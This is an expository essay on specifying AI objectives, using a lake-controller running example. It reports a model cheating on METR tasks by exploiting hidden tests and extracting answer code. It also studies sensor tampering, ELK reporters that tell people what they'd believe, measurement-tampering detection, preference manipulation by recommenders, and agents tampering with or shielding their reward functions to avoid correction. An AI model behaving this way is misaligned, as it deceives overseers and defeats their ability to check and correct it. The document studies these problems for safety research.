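Even an objective that a finite record can decide, such as "Complete this task within the budget", can be difficult. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, found this when it evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

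GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same software set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends on what one does with such runs:

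| Runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discarded | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Its tasks don't give reliable results anywhere near 270 hours, and discarding the runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR believes the model is not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

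Still, the same runs produced estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20, depending on what "completed" refers to. The cheating runs are successes if it refers to passing the scorer, just as a hacked sensor gives a perfect score for the lake, but failures if it refers to solving the task within the rules, which is clearly what METR means. Under METR's meaning, though, a low estimate can come from a model that could have solved the task honestly but cheated instead. Discarding the cheating runs is an attempt to estimate what the model can do when it doesn't cheat, but the resulting interval is so wide that the remaining runs provide little evidence about that.

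METR's definition also depends on somebody detecting the cheating, and METR thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat. In November METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the results and found none of them useful. That result depends on what the researchers count as useful, because the task has no hidden test suite for checking whether a model has completed it.

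## Finding the named thing inside a learned world model

Hibbard's proposal to score the water itself rather than the sensor reading assumes that someone can identify which part of the system's world model represents the water. That may be the hardest part of the job when the system has learned the model by itself.

Suppose that in June the lake's controller is evaluating a plan to open the sluice. Its world model first predicts the state of things on 1 July if the sluice opens. The prediction comes out in the model's own ontology, the stock of objects and properties in which it represents the world, which might be a few tidy variables or a list of several thousand numbers. The system then applies the objective to that representation. Write $z(a)$ for the state that the model predicts after plan $a$, $c$ for the rule that reads the safety of the water off that state, and $U$ for the objective.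 The plan's score is

$$U\big(c(z(a))\big).$$

The lake itself doesn't appear in the formula, so the manager's words guide the system towards safe water only if $c$ picks out the right part of the representation. Otherwise, the system will plan for the wrong thing, even if she chose her words well and the predictions are accurate.

An engineer who builds the model by hand can write $c$ in one line because he has named one of the variables "bacteria". Nobody names the variables of a learned model, and many of them are latent, meaning that the model infers them and never observes them directly. Further learning can replace these latent variables with others.

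### The diamond maximiser

*Ontology identification problem*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, studies this with the deliberately simple goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal avoids arguments about what "safe" means, because the amount of diamond is just the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The imagined agent has unlimited computing power.

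The programmers can still fail in two ways. They may not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of, which the article calls the problem of unknown substrate. Or they may know exactly what diamonds are but not how to find them in the agent's model, which is the problem of unknown representation.

AIXI has the second problem in an extreme form. One of the programs it considers might contain a perfect model of every atom on Earth. The programmers would know how to read the program's output, a prediction of what the webcam will send next, but they wouldn't know where in the program to count the diamonds. If they rewarded pictures of diamonds instead, the agent would hold pictures of diamonds in front of the webcam.

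Designers could restrict the agent to hypotheses they can read. Arbital's imagined agent "AIXI-atomic" considers only universes made of classical atoms, roughly as physicists pictured them in 1900. Every hypothesis is then a list of atoms, so the counting rule works on all of them. But none of these hypotheses correctly describes our universe. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest available explanation is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling the webcam. It would then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the simulation, and nobody can say what it would do to ours in the process.

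In Arbital's metaphor, this agent cares only about fundamental carbon, carbon atoms that aren't made of anything smaller. An agent that assigned 99.9999% probability to quantum physics, but gave every universe made of quarks the same score, would have the same defect. Nothing it did could change its score in those universes, so its choices would depend entirely on the possibilities that made up the remaining 0.0001%.

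A sensible agent would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and keep making diamonds. Arbital, which calls this step utility rebinding, says there is no known general formula for it. The step also involves decisions that the original goal doesn't settle. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons. Whoever wrote the goal before anyone knew about neutrons had no view on whether it counts as carbon. This is open texture again, and the agent would encounter it by learning what a familiar thing is made of.

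According to Arbital, a real system would probably meet this problem long before it discovered new physics, when it found a more efficient way to represent things it already knew about. The lake controller might begin with a single variable for bacteria and, after a second summer of data, replace it with five variables for different strains and one for what the sediment releases. A rule that reads the old variable would then get either no value or whatever the system now stores in its place.

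A commenter on the article objected that the difficulty comes from the toy example, because nobody sensible would write "diamond" into a fixed ontology by hand. The commenter argued that a system which has learned from its observations what a diamond is could use the same learning mechanism to work out what a diamond is under the new physics. This seems right about new physics, and large language models make it more convincing, since they use the word "carbon" correctly in both chemistry and physics lessons. But the system still has to learn the difference between a diamond and something else that produces the same observations. The commenter agreed that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, and disliked only this way of describing it.

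### A corridor with five places

Peter de Blanc had already tried to construct a rebinding rule for very small models in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). He says an agent has an ontological crisis when it replaces the ontology in which its goal was defined, so that the goal may no longer be well-defined.

His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and that state produces an observation. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. The old model's matrices are $T_0^x$ and $A_0$, and the new model's are $T_1^x$ and $A_1$.

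De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ from the new states to the old ones. The map can be probabilistic, so one new state might correspond to two old states with 50% probability each. If $U$ is the old utility function, the new one is $U\circ\phi$, which translates a new state into old terms and scores it as before. He also needs a map in the other direction, which he writes as $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse.

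He chooses the two maps by a test borrowed from computer science, called bisimulation, in which each model has to be able to stand in for the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, translate the present state into the old model, let the old model predict, and translate the answer back. The result should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in reverse, and both models should predict the same observations. To measure closeness he uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

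$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero if the approximation $q$ equals the true distribution $p$, and grows as $q$ gives less probability to things that happen. For matrices he adds up the divergences of the columns. The maps should make this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_x\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

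(The last two terms follow de Blanc's description in words. His printed formula has an extra factor there that doesn't fit the sizes of the matrices.)

His example is an agent in a corridor that it models as four places in a row. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc ran a hill-climbing program, which starts from random maps and keeps small changes that reduce the total. It found several local optima, and the best map after ten runs was this:

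| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The fit isn't perfect. Suppose the agent is at the right end of the new corridor and steps left. In old terms it goes from place 4 to place 3, and $\phi^{-1}$ translates old place 3 as new place 4 with probability 0.715 and as new place 3 with probability 0.283. The correct answer is new place 4, so this prediction adds $\log_2(1/0.715)$, about 0.48 bits, to the total.

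The goal is still preserved. The old utility was 1 for place 4 and 0 elsewhere. Only new place 5, the right end, maps to old place 4, so the new utility is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. The goal is preserved because the agent can see the right end. If $\phi$ had mapped new place 5 entirely to some other old place, the old model would have assigned zero probability to seeing the right end from there, and the divergence would have been infinite.

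A goal about the middle of the corridor has no such support. Suppose the programmer had written "stand in place 3". The same map gives new place 4 a utility of 1 and new place 3 a utility of about 0.5, so the agent goes to the place next to the right end. That is correct if the programmer meant "one step from the right end" and wrong if she meant "third from the left". In the original four-place corridor, both phrases described the same place, so she had no reason to choose between them.

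De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says he wants to start work on the subject rather than settle it. The computation is intractable for large ontologies. The method doesn't cover continuous models, models with time steps of different lengths, or an agent that gets new sensors. De Blanc could also write down both models as matrices with labelled states, which nobody can do for a large neural network. This limit matters more now than it did in 2011.

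### The pointers problem

A person and a machine can have different ontologies even if neither ontology changes. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) treats this mismatch as the central difficulty of specifying what people want. People mostly care about trees, cars and other people, which they infer from what they see and hear. In statistical terms, their values are functions of latent variables in their own world models. They care about the true values of these variables, not just their own estimates. The manager, for example, wants the water to be safe, not just to believe that it is.

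In many cases, a person will never find out whether she got what she wanted, so her objective can't be checked even afterwards. Wentworth's example is paying someone to engrave your name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. You would be quite unhappy if the engraver had left your name off, but you might never observe anything that revealed the mistake.

The problem is harder if the latent variable corresponds to nothing real. Someone who values the happiness of ghosts wants real ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but there are probably no ghosts. Wentworth presents this as a dilemma for a machine trying to help her. If it plans with her world model, it inherits her mistakes, but the things she values may not be defined in a better model.

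Statisticians raised a similar worry long before. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt, who complained in 1984 that researchers named the factors in their models and then treated them as real things. He considered "verbal ability" only shorthand for the correlations between certain tests, though he thought such variables could still be extremely useful. A psychologist can use them to summarise test scores, but telling a machine to maximise verbal ability is more of a problem, because the name may not refer to anything beyond those correlations.

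Wentworth took the problem's name from posts by Abram Demski, who uses depression as an example. Depression may be a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no hidden condition causing them, though people talk about it as if there were one. A machine could model every link between the symptoms and have no variable for depression. It should be better than we are at helping depressed people, but its objective would refer to something that isn't in its model. Merely convincing people that their depression is gone must not satisfy that objective.

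Wentworth would look for the best translation between the two models. Demski doubts that this is quite what a person should want, partly because there may be no good translation. He points out that we sometimes trust another person's judgement of a hidden condition above our own. A patient may trust an excellent psychiatrist to judge how depressed she is better than she can, even though the psychiatrist's theory of depression is nothing like hers. Demski concludes that a machine should use models that people themselves would expect to track what they care about. He also wants the machine to learn people's prior beliefs along with their values, because people wouldn't accept a plan based on beliefs they don't trust. Some readers were horrified by this, because human beliefs are often terrible. Demski replies that he means the beliefs people would endorse on reflection.

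A reviewer of Wentworth's post proposed something closer to de Blanc's map. Someone would define the rewards on a deliberately loose ontology, and the system would admit only hypotheses that come with a map from their own states back to that ontology. Every hypothesis the system could adopt would then already have a reward, so it would never have an ontological crisis. But if the starting ontology is too restrictive, the true hypothesis has no map and the system can't adopt it, which is what went wrong with AIXI-atomic.

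Other critics thought the problem was exaggerated, because someone who stops believing in ghosts still has a family to protect and most of her other reasons for acting. Others pointed out that a very capable machine will understand English, so we can name what we want in a sentence and let the machine find the matching variable. That argument looks much stronger now than it did in 2020. Wentworth replied that even if the machine has a matching variable, people still have to make its objective depend on that variable. The "let's hack" case fits his reply, since a system that writes this before exploiting a scorer has presumably understood that the scorer and the task are different.

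### Two reporters that pass the same test

If the machine's model contains the right information, perhaps we can train the machine to report it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a system that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, then searches for plans whose predicted readings look good. Some of those plans tamper with the cameras. The predictor's internal state may then contain information about the tampering even though the predicted pictures look perfect.

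The obvious solution is to add a reporter, a second component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the water safe?" People train it on situations they understand well enough to answer the questions themselves. At least two reporters would do well in this training. One translates the predictor's state into plain language. The other uses the state to work out what a person would see and gives the answer that person would believe.

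| Situation at the lake | Translator answers | Simulator of human belief answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean water, working sensor reads 3 | safe | safe |
| Sewage, working sensor reads 900 | unsafe | unsafe |
| Sewage, sensor reads 3, but the inspector finds the cut cable | unsafe | unsafe |
| Sewage, sensor reads 3, and nobody can detect the tampering | unsafe | safe |

The two reporters differ only in the last row, and nobody can correctly label that row for the training data, because anyone who could would have detected the tampering. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that training on perfect labels does not favor either reporter. Imperfect labels are worse because they can favor the simulator. If people are fooled into mislabeling 10 of 1,000 training cases, the simulator can match all 1,000 labels and the translator only 990.

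In CoinRun, the designers could move the coin to find out which goal the agent had learned. Here a tester can't build a case that would distinguish the two reporters. Both will score the same on an advance check made up of questions that people can answer, however many questions it has.

Researchers therefore looked for something other than the answers to select on. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more when the predictor's state changes, in the hope that a translator's answers depend on more of that state than a simulator's do. The same page gives a counterexample in which a bad reporter uses the predictor's state as a random seed to choose one of the possible worlds that fit what a person would see, and then describes that world. Its answers vary a great deal without showing whether the water is safe.

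*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes, in its formal setting, that each feature of the human's ontology is a weighted sum of features in the machine's. If so, part of the difficulty goes away, because a translator can be very simple. But the right weights still have to come from cases people can label. If some direction in the machine's features never varies in those cases, its weight could be anything without changing any answer, just as the weight on lava dropped out of Alice's reward function.

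### Looking for tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned part of this into an experiment in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They had no machine that tampers, so they wrote the tampering themselves. In the clearest of their four datasets, each example is a short Python program with a "vault", a list that starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" then act on the vault. Three measurements then check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. In one example the robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements still come out positive because the protector has put in an equally hard rock and rewritten the two functions that report shininess and contents.

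Roger and colleagues split the data into a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where they are sometimes wrong and the detection method is given no labels showing when. They first trained a language model to predict the measurements, which it did well on this dataset, with an AUROC of 0.97. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then tested how well the detection method ranked programs that kept the diamond above programs that only appeared to.

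One method uses several measurements. When two are positive and the third is negative, something like tampering has probably been tried and failed. The researchers trained a probe to recognise these inconsistent cases and hoped that it would also recognise successful tampering. The probe is a simple classifier that takes the numbers inside the network as its input. At the lake, a controller that overwrote one of three sensors would produce the same kind of inconsistency. If it overwrote all three on its first attempt, the probe would have no failed attempts to learn from.

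On the vaults, four methods beat the simple baselines, but the paper is inconsistent about how well they did. According to the main text, they did not come close to a probe trained on the true answers, but in the summary table several did. On stories about an AI with a profit target, the probe for inconsistent measurements did best but was still far from perfect, and some baselines did worse than chance, tending to rank the fakes above the real successes. In the last dataset, the task is to tell whether a function is correct or merely passes its tests. Roger and colleagues consider this the closest to a problem that engineers would soon have, and none of their new methods significantly closed the gap there. The hand-made tampering does at least resemble real behavior, since in 2026 METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol exploit hidden tests without anybody having written the exploit for it.

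### What probes have found

Much of the work since then has gone into probes designed to detect what a language model treats as true. Researchers take statements known to be true or false, record the network's internal activations as it processes each one, and look for a direction in those activations that separates the true statements from the false. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes generalise reasonably well from limited supervision and suggests that they may be a promising way to elicit latent knowledge, but acknowledges that the main challenge is generalising to questions whose answers people can't verify.

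*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) is more sceptical of probes. Most earlier probes put every statement on a single scale from false to true. A statement about something that never occurred in the training data belongs at neither end, but the probe still assigns it to one, sometimes with high confidence. People also supply the labels. We can look at a map and label "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false, but this doesn't tell us how the model classifies it. A probe trained on such labels may find what people know rather than what the model "knows", and a reporter has to distinguish the two.

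A high score on familiar facts doesn't remove this doubt. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested probes trained on plain statements on held-out statements in a chat format. The probes ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in the smaller Qwen 3 8B. The researchers then applied such probes to falsehoods that people of some earlier era believed, and they warn that the probes may track how coherent or likely a statement sounds. For ordinary facts, "true" and "sounds likely" mostly coincide, but a plausible error sounds likely and is false, and well-hidden tampering produces this kind of error.

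The design of *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) shows how hard it is to test for this. The researchers ask a model each question five times in its normal assistant role and keep the question only if the model consistently answers correctly. Then they have the model play a character who denies that answer, and check whether any of eight earlier probes still detects the original answer. This is a careful way to make sure the model had the information, but it limits the test to questions whose answers people already know.

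The most encouraging recent evidence comes from asking models directly. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's belief about an event from a large number of its responses, then measures how much of that belief's predictive power a single stated probability retains. For the best models, it retains over 90%. Weaker models' stated probabilities are significantly worse summaries of their beliefs, and those beliefs are much less coherently related to what the models do. So more capable models seem to state the same beliefs that they act on, which would make a reporter's job easier. But the paper measures consistency, so a model whose statements and actions both followed what people believe would also do well.

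### Concepts that carry over

Translation may be easier than it looks because different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. Wentworth calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. An alien with a very different world model would still notice that there are many trees, and that examining one helps to predict what others are like.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem that makes part of this precise. Suppose the manager and the controller each have a probabilistic model of two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and each model has its own latent variable, $\Lambda_M$ for the manager and $\Lambda_C$ for the controller. The theorem needs these conditions:

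- Agreement: both models give the same probabilities for $X_1$ and $X_2$.
- Mediation: in each model, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once you know the latent variable, so it explains everything that connects them.
- Redundancy: $X_1$ alone is enough to determine $\Lambda_M$, and so is $X_2$ alone.

If these conditions hold, $\Lambda_M$ is a function of $\Lambda_C$, whatever variable the controller uses. Everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common has to pass through $\Lambda_C$. Since $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine $\Lambda_M$, it is among the things they have in common, so $\Lambda_C$ must determine it too. The converse also holds. The controller might use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as its latent variable, so the manager can be sure of a translation only if each of them determines $\Lambda_M$. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent.

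Temperature is their standard example. Any sizeable chunk of gas in a closed container at equilibrium gives nearly the same temperature, and once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing about one chunk from the details of a distant one. These conditions rarely hold exactly, so the theorem allows for error. For example, if you flip a coin with an unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, the bias explains everything the batches have in common, and both batches will nearly always have the same majority, heads or tails. Knowing the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, where a full bit would mean the bias gave no information about it.

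Natural latents don't always exist. If each batch contains only one flip, the two flips are still correlated through the bias, but neither determines anything about the other with certainty. There is then no natural latent, so the theorem doesn't apply.

At the lake, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be large sets of water samples from the north and south bays. If the water is well mixed, either set reveals the contamination level, and the remaining scatter in the two bays is unrelated. Any model that makes the same predictions and fully explains the link between the bays must then contain the contamination level in some form. This would be better than hoping that the controller has a variable for it. The argument fails if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two readings from a sensor that the controller has overwritten, because neither reading then depends on the water.

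The theorem also doesn't show where in the controller's model to look. "A function of $\Lambda_C$" could be very complicated, and Wentworth and Lorell admit that the agents still have to work out which words go with which natural latents. The agreement condition is also hard to meet, because we want the controller for its better predictions, so its model and the manager's will agree about only some things. And a trained network may agree with us only on the kind of data it has already encountered, like the models in Barman and colleagues' report that added correctly up to a certain length, beyond which their accuracy collapsed.

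Only experiments can show whether trained networks use such variables. Wentworth and Lorell cite several encouraging signs. Researchers have found apparent representations of human concepts inside neural networks, engineers can merge separately trained networks and get one that works, and Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that modern networks largely converge on common representations. Babies also provide some evidence, since they learn a new word from a handful of examples and so must already have a short list of things it could mean.

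An older experiment, *Asking without Telling* (2020), found a less consistent match. It let categories emerge from two early language models, ELMo and BERT, without specifying which ones to look for, and then compared them with human categories. Both models picked out measurable quantities and separated small numbers from large ones, but only ELMo had a category for people and only BERT had one for dates. Finding a human concept in one network therefore didn't guarantee finding it in another. This isn't strong evidence against convergence, because both models are tiny by today's standards and the researchers say their method can miss structure that is there.

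Even if the hypothesis is right, it helps with some words much more than with others. Contamination in a well-mixed lake may well be a natural latent, but "safe to swim in" almost certainly isn't, because it covers bacteria, algal toxins and anything else that might harm a swimmer, and a sample that reveals one of these needn't reveal the others. The engineer would do better to look for each hazard separately in the controller's model and combine them by a rule that the manager has approved, though he would still miss any hazard he didn't think to look for, such as algal toxins.

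## Objectives whose target the system can influence

The lake's controller can change the water and perhaps the sensor reading, but it can't change how many bacteria make a swimmer ill. Some objectives have no fixed standard like this. A company might tell a system to maximise users' approval next December, or to do whatever its overseer will endorse next month. These objectives are clear enough, since a survey in December will show whether users approve, but the system can raise approval either by improving what users judge or by changing how they judge it.

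The second method works without a delusion box or any false reading, because users who have come to like what they get really approve of it.

### A radio station and its listeners

Suppose a system chooses the programmes for an internet radio station, and its objective is "In December, listeners approve of the station." Now, 60% of listeners approve, and most like long interviews. The system could improve the interviews, which would raise approval to 70%. It could also broadcast more and more shouting matches until listeners came to like them. Approval in December would then be 90%, but only 40% would approve of the same schedule if they still had today's tastes.

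Write $A(a,\theta)$ for the share of listeners who approve of the schedule under plan $a$, judged by tastes $\theta$. Which plan wins depends on the choice of $\theta$:

| Tastes used as the standard | Better interviews | Changed tastes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those listeners have in December | 0.7 | 0.9 | changed tastes |
| Those they have now | 0.7 | 0.4 | better interviews |
| Those they would have had without the system, if these would have stayed the same | 0.7 | 0.4 | better interviews |
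| Those they would have had without the system, if half the listeners would have come to like shouting matches anyway | 0.6 | 0.65 | changed tastes |

The last row uses one more invented figure, that half (0.5) of shouting-match fans would approve of the better interviews. The first plan then scores the average of 0.7 and 0.5, and the second the average of 0.4 and 0.9. The second plan, changing tastes, scores higher whenever more than about 43% of listeners would have changed by themselves.

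On the December reading, plan $a$ scores $A(a,\theta_a)$, where $\theta_a$ denotes the tastes that plan $a$ produces. The objective is clear because every plan has exactly one score, but it has no fixed target because the tastes used to judge a plan depend on the plan. The people are the same under every plan, so this differs from the earlier ambiguity about which residents a council means.

The words also most naturally refer to tastes as they are in December. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that satisfying expressed preferences doesn't show whether a system respects people or shapes what they want.

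### Learning processes that a system can rig

A designer who isn't sure what people want may let the system learn its reward function while it works. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when a system can steer what it learns. Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and settles which by asking one parent. The banker's reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1, so the child scores more if the answer is "banker".

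Let $h$ be the complete record of what the system did and observed, $\mu$ a possible world, and $\xi$ the system's prior probabilities for the worlds. A learning process $\rho$ is a rule that gives each reward function $R$ a probability after each record. It is *uninfluenceable* if some rule $\eta$, which depends only on the world, yields the same probabilities:

$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi).$$

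The system's actions can then help it find out which world it is in, but they can't affect which reward function is right in that world.

Being *unriggable* is a weaker condition. The average reward function after record $h$ is $e_\rho(h)=\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R$. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the expected value of $e_\rho(h)$ is the same whatever policy the system follows, and riggable otherwise.

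If the parents always agree, the child's learning process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can pick a career by picking a parent. If each parent's answer is instead an independent coin toss between the two careers, asking either parent gives a 50% chance of "banker", so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents would disagree, neither career is correct until the child decides whom to ask.

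Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse: every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, defined over a large enough set of possible worlds, with the same average reward function after every record and therefore the same best behaviour. This result offers limited reassurance because the counterpart can contain odd reward functions. In the coin-toss case, the reward function for the world where both parents say "banker" is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

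Unriggable processes can still lead to very bad outcomes. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The process is unriggable because the chance of ending up with a reward for white's victory is 50% either way. But the program will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

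Riggable processes produce stranger behaviour. Armstrong and colleagues trained agents in a small grid world with money, a stethoscope and two parents, where the mother's answer counted as correct. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent still went to ask her and earned 9.5, although going straight to the money would have earned it 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them and took the money. Because it had asked neither parent, its reward function was still undecided and it scored 4.9, but by the doctor's reward function it had earned −0.1.

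The radio station's December survey is also riggable. Armstrong and colleagues think that almost any learning process is riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers of an uninfluenceable process must decide a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent".

### Eight standards and what they cost

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) stated the problem in general form. The reward for a step is $R_\theta(s,a,s')$, where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after action $a$, and $\theta$ is the person's tastes, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change $\theta$ as well as $s$. An objective creates an incentive for influence if *every* policy that is optimal under it makes $\theta$ develop differently than if the system did nothing.

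In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who at first doesn't want to see them. The first one lowers the system's score by 100 points but also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one raises the score by 100. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, converting him gives it a positive total from the third step onward.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find a drawback in each:

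| Standard | Drawback |
|---|---|
| Judge each moment by the person's state at that moment | Rewards making people easier to please, as with Bob |
| Judge everything by the final state | Ignores all earlier objections, so it gives influence even freer rein |
| Judge everything by the initial state | Locks people into old views and can make them miserable later |
| Judge by the states that would have occurred without the system | Gives up on helping people improve further, and can still reward influence |
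| Judge each moment by the current state, but forbid any change to how the person develops | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Count only the immediate reward | Still rewards quick tricks such as clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Judge by one state chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and the system may still move people away from it |
| Act only if every state the person could reach rates the policy at least as good as inaction | Often permits only doing nothing |

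A system that uses the initial standard can still change a person's preferences, even though it seems to have nothing to gain from doing so. Carroll and colleagues give an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. A system that goes by his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, which changes his preferences away from the ones the system is using.

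At the radio station, the last standard rules out the shouting matches because they score 0.4 by present tastes, while doing nothing scores 0.6. It allows the better interviews as long as people who had come to like shouting matches would also prefer them to the old interviews. If those people would object even slightly, the system has to leave the schedule unchanged.

Planning over a shorter period doesn't reliably help either. Suppose monthly approval is 0.4 for the six months it takes to change listeners' tastes and 0.9 afterwards, while better interviews keep it at 0.7. Over $n$ months the totals are $2.4+0.9(n-6)$ and $0.7n$, so changing tastes scores higher only if the system plans more than 15 months ahead. But clickbait attracts clicks immediately and loses trust later, so a short horizon favours it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring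 longer horizons.

Some of these standards are already in use, though nobody chose them as answers to this question. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to the first. Having people compare a language model's answers after reading them resembles the second, because they favor answers that have persuaded or flattered them.

### Putting the standard out of reach

The simplest remedy is to evaluate plans with the reward function the system has now. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call this current-reward-function optimisation and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber. If $\Theta_t$ is the reward function installed at time $t$, the system at time $k$ maximises

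$$\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_k)\quad\text{instead of}\quad\sum_{t>k}R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the state at time $t$. Installing an easier reward function later then earns nothing directly.

An agent that evaluates plans with its current reward function may still have a reason to protect that function from change. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that should collect diamonds, but whose initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the mistake. An ordinary agent tampers with the settings so that it is rewarded for both rocks and diamonds, and collects both. An agent that uses its current function, and takes into account that a new function would change its later actions, avoids the user and collects rocks. Another agent also uses its current function, but plans as if that function would govern all its later actions. It has no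 reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected and collects diamonds. This last result assumes that the reward function affects nothing apart from the agent's behaviour. If other people could read the function, for example, the agent might change it to win their cooperation.

At the radio station, this method uses a model of January's tastes, so the system chooses the better interviews. A model that never changes has the drawbacks of Carroll and colleagues' initial standard. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, therefore combines present values with regular updates. His system would simulate a possible future and let a model of each present-day person explore it and score it from 0 to 1. Future people's scores don't count, because the system might have altered them. The system then relearns everyone's values periodically, whether or not its current utility function favours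 doing so. Hibbard thinks people would regard a world run by their old values as a catastrophe, much as we would object to living by the prejudices of past centuries.

He also counts only people who exist now, so the system gains nothing by creating people who are easily pleased. He treats anyone who dies in a simulated future as scoring it 0, so killing the dissatisfied doesn't raise the average. But updates won't necessarily undo influence that has already happened. Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob, once converted, may say in the next survey that he likes conspiracy theories.

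Another approach is to refer to what people would have said if the system had not been there. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a reward function in an envelope. If the system is told to maximise the function that somebody put there an hour ago, it can't influence the target. If it is told to maximise the function that will be there in an hour, it can write its own. If it is told to maximise the function that *would have been* there in an hour had nobody switched it on, writing its own doesn't change the target.

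This construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but nobody can open the imaginary envelope, so the system has to predict its contents from a causal model. The station's table shows how much can depend on that prediction. Everitt and colleagues add that such a system may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it in the imaginary history. For example, it might ignore listeners' complaints about a programme it had invented, because without the system there would have been nothing to complain about.

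Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, apply the idea to selected parts of the world. They call something delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. The score for action $a$ is then

$$U(a,\,Z_{\bar a}),$$

where $Z_{\bar a}$ is how the delicate part $Z$ would have developed under a default action $\bar a$. The system gets credit for its other effects but not for those that work through $Z$.

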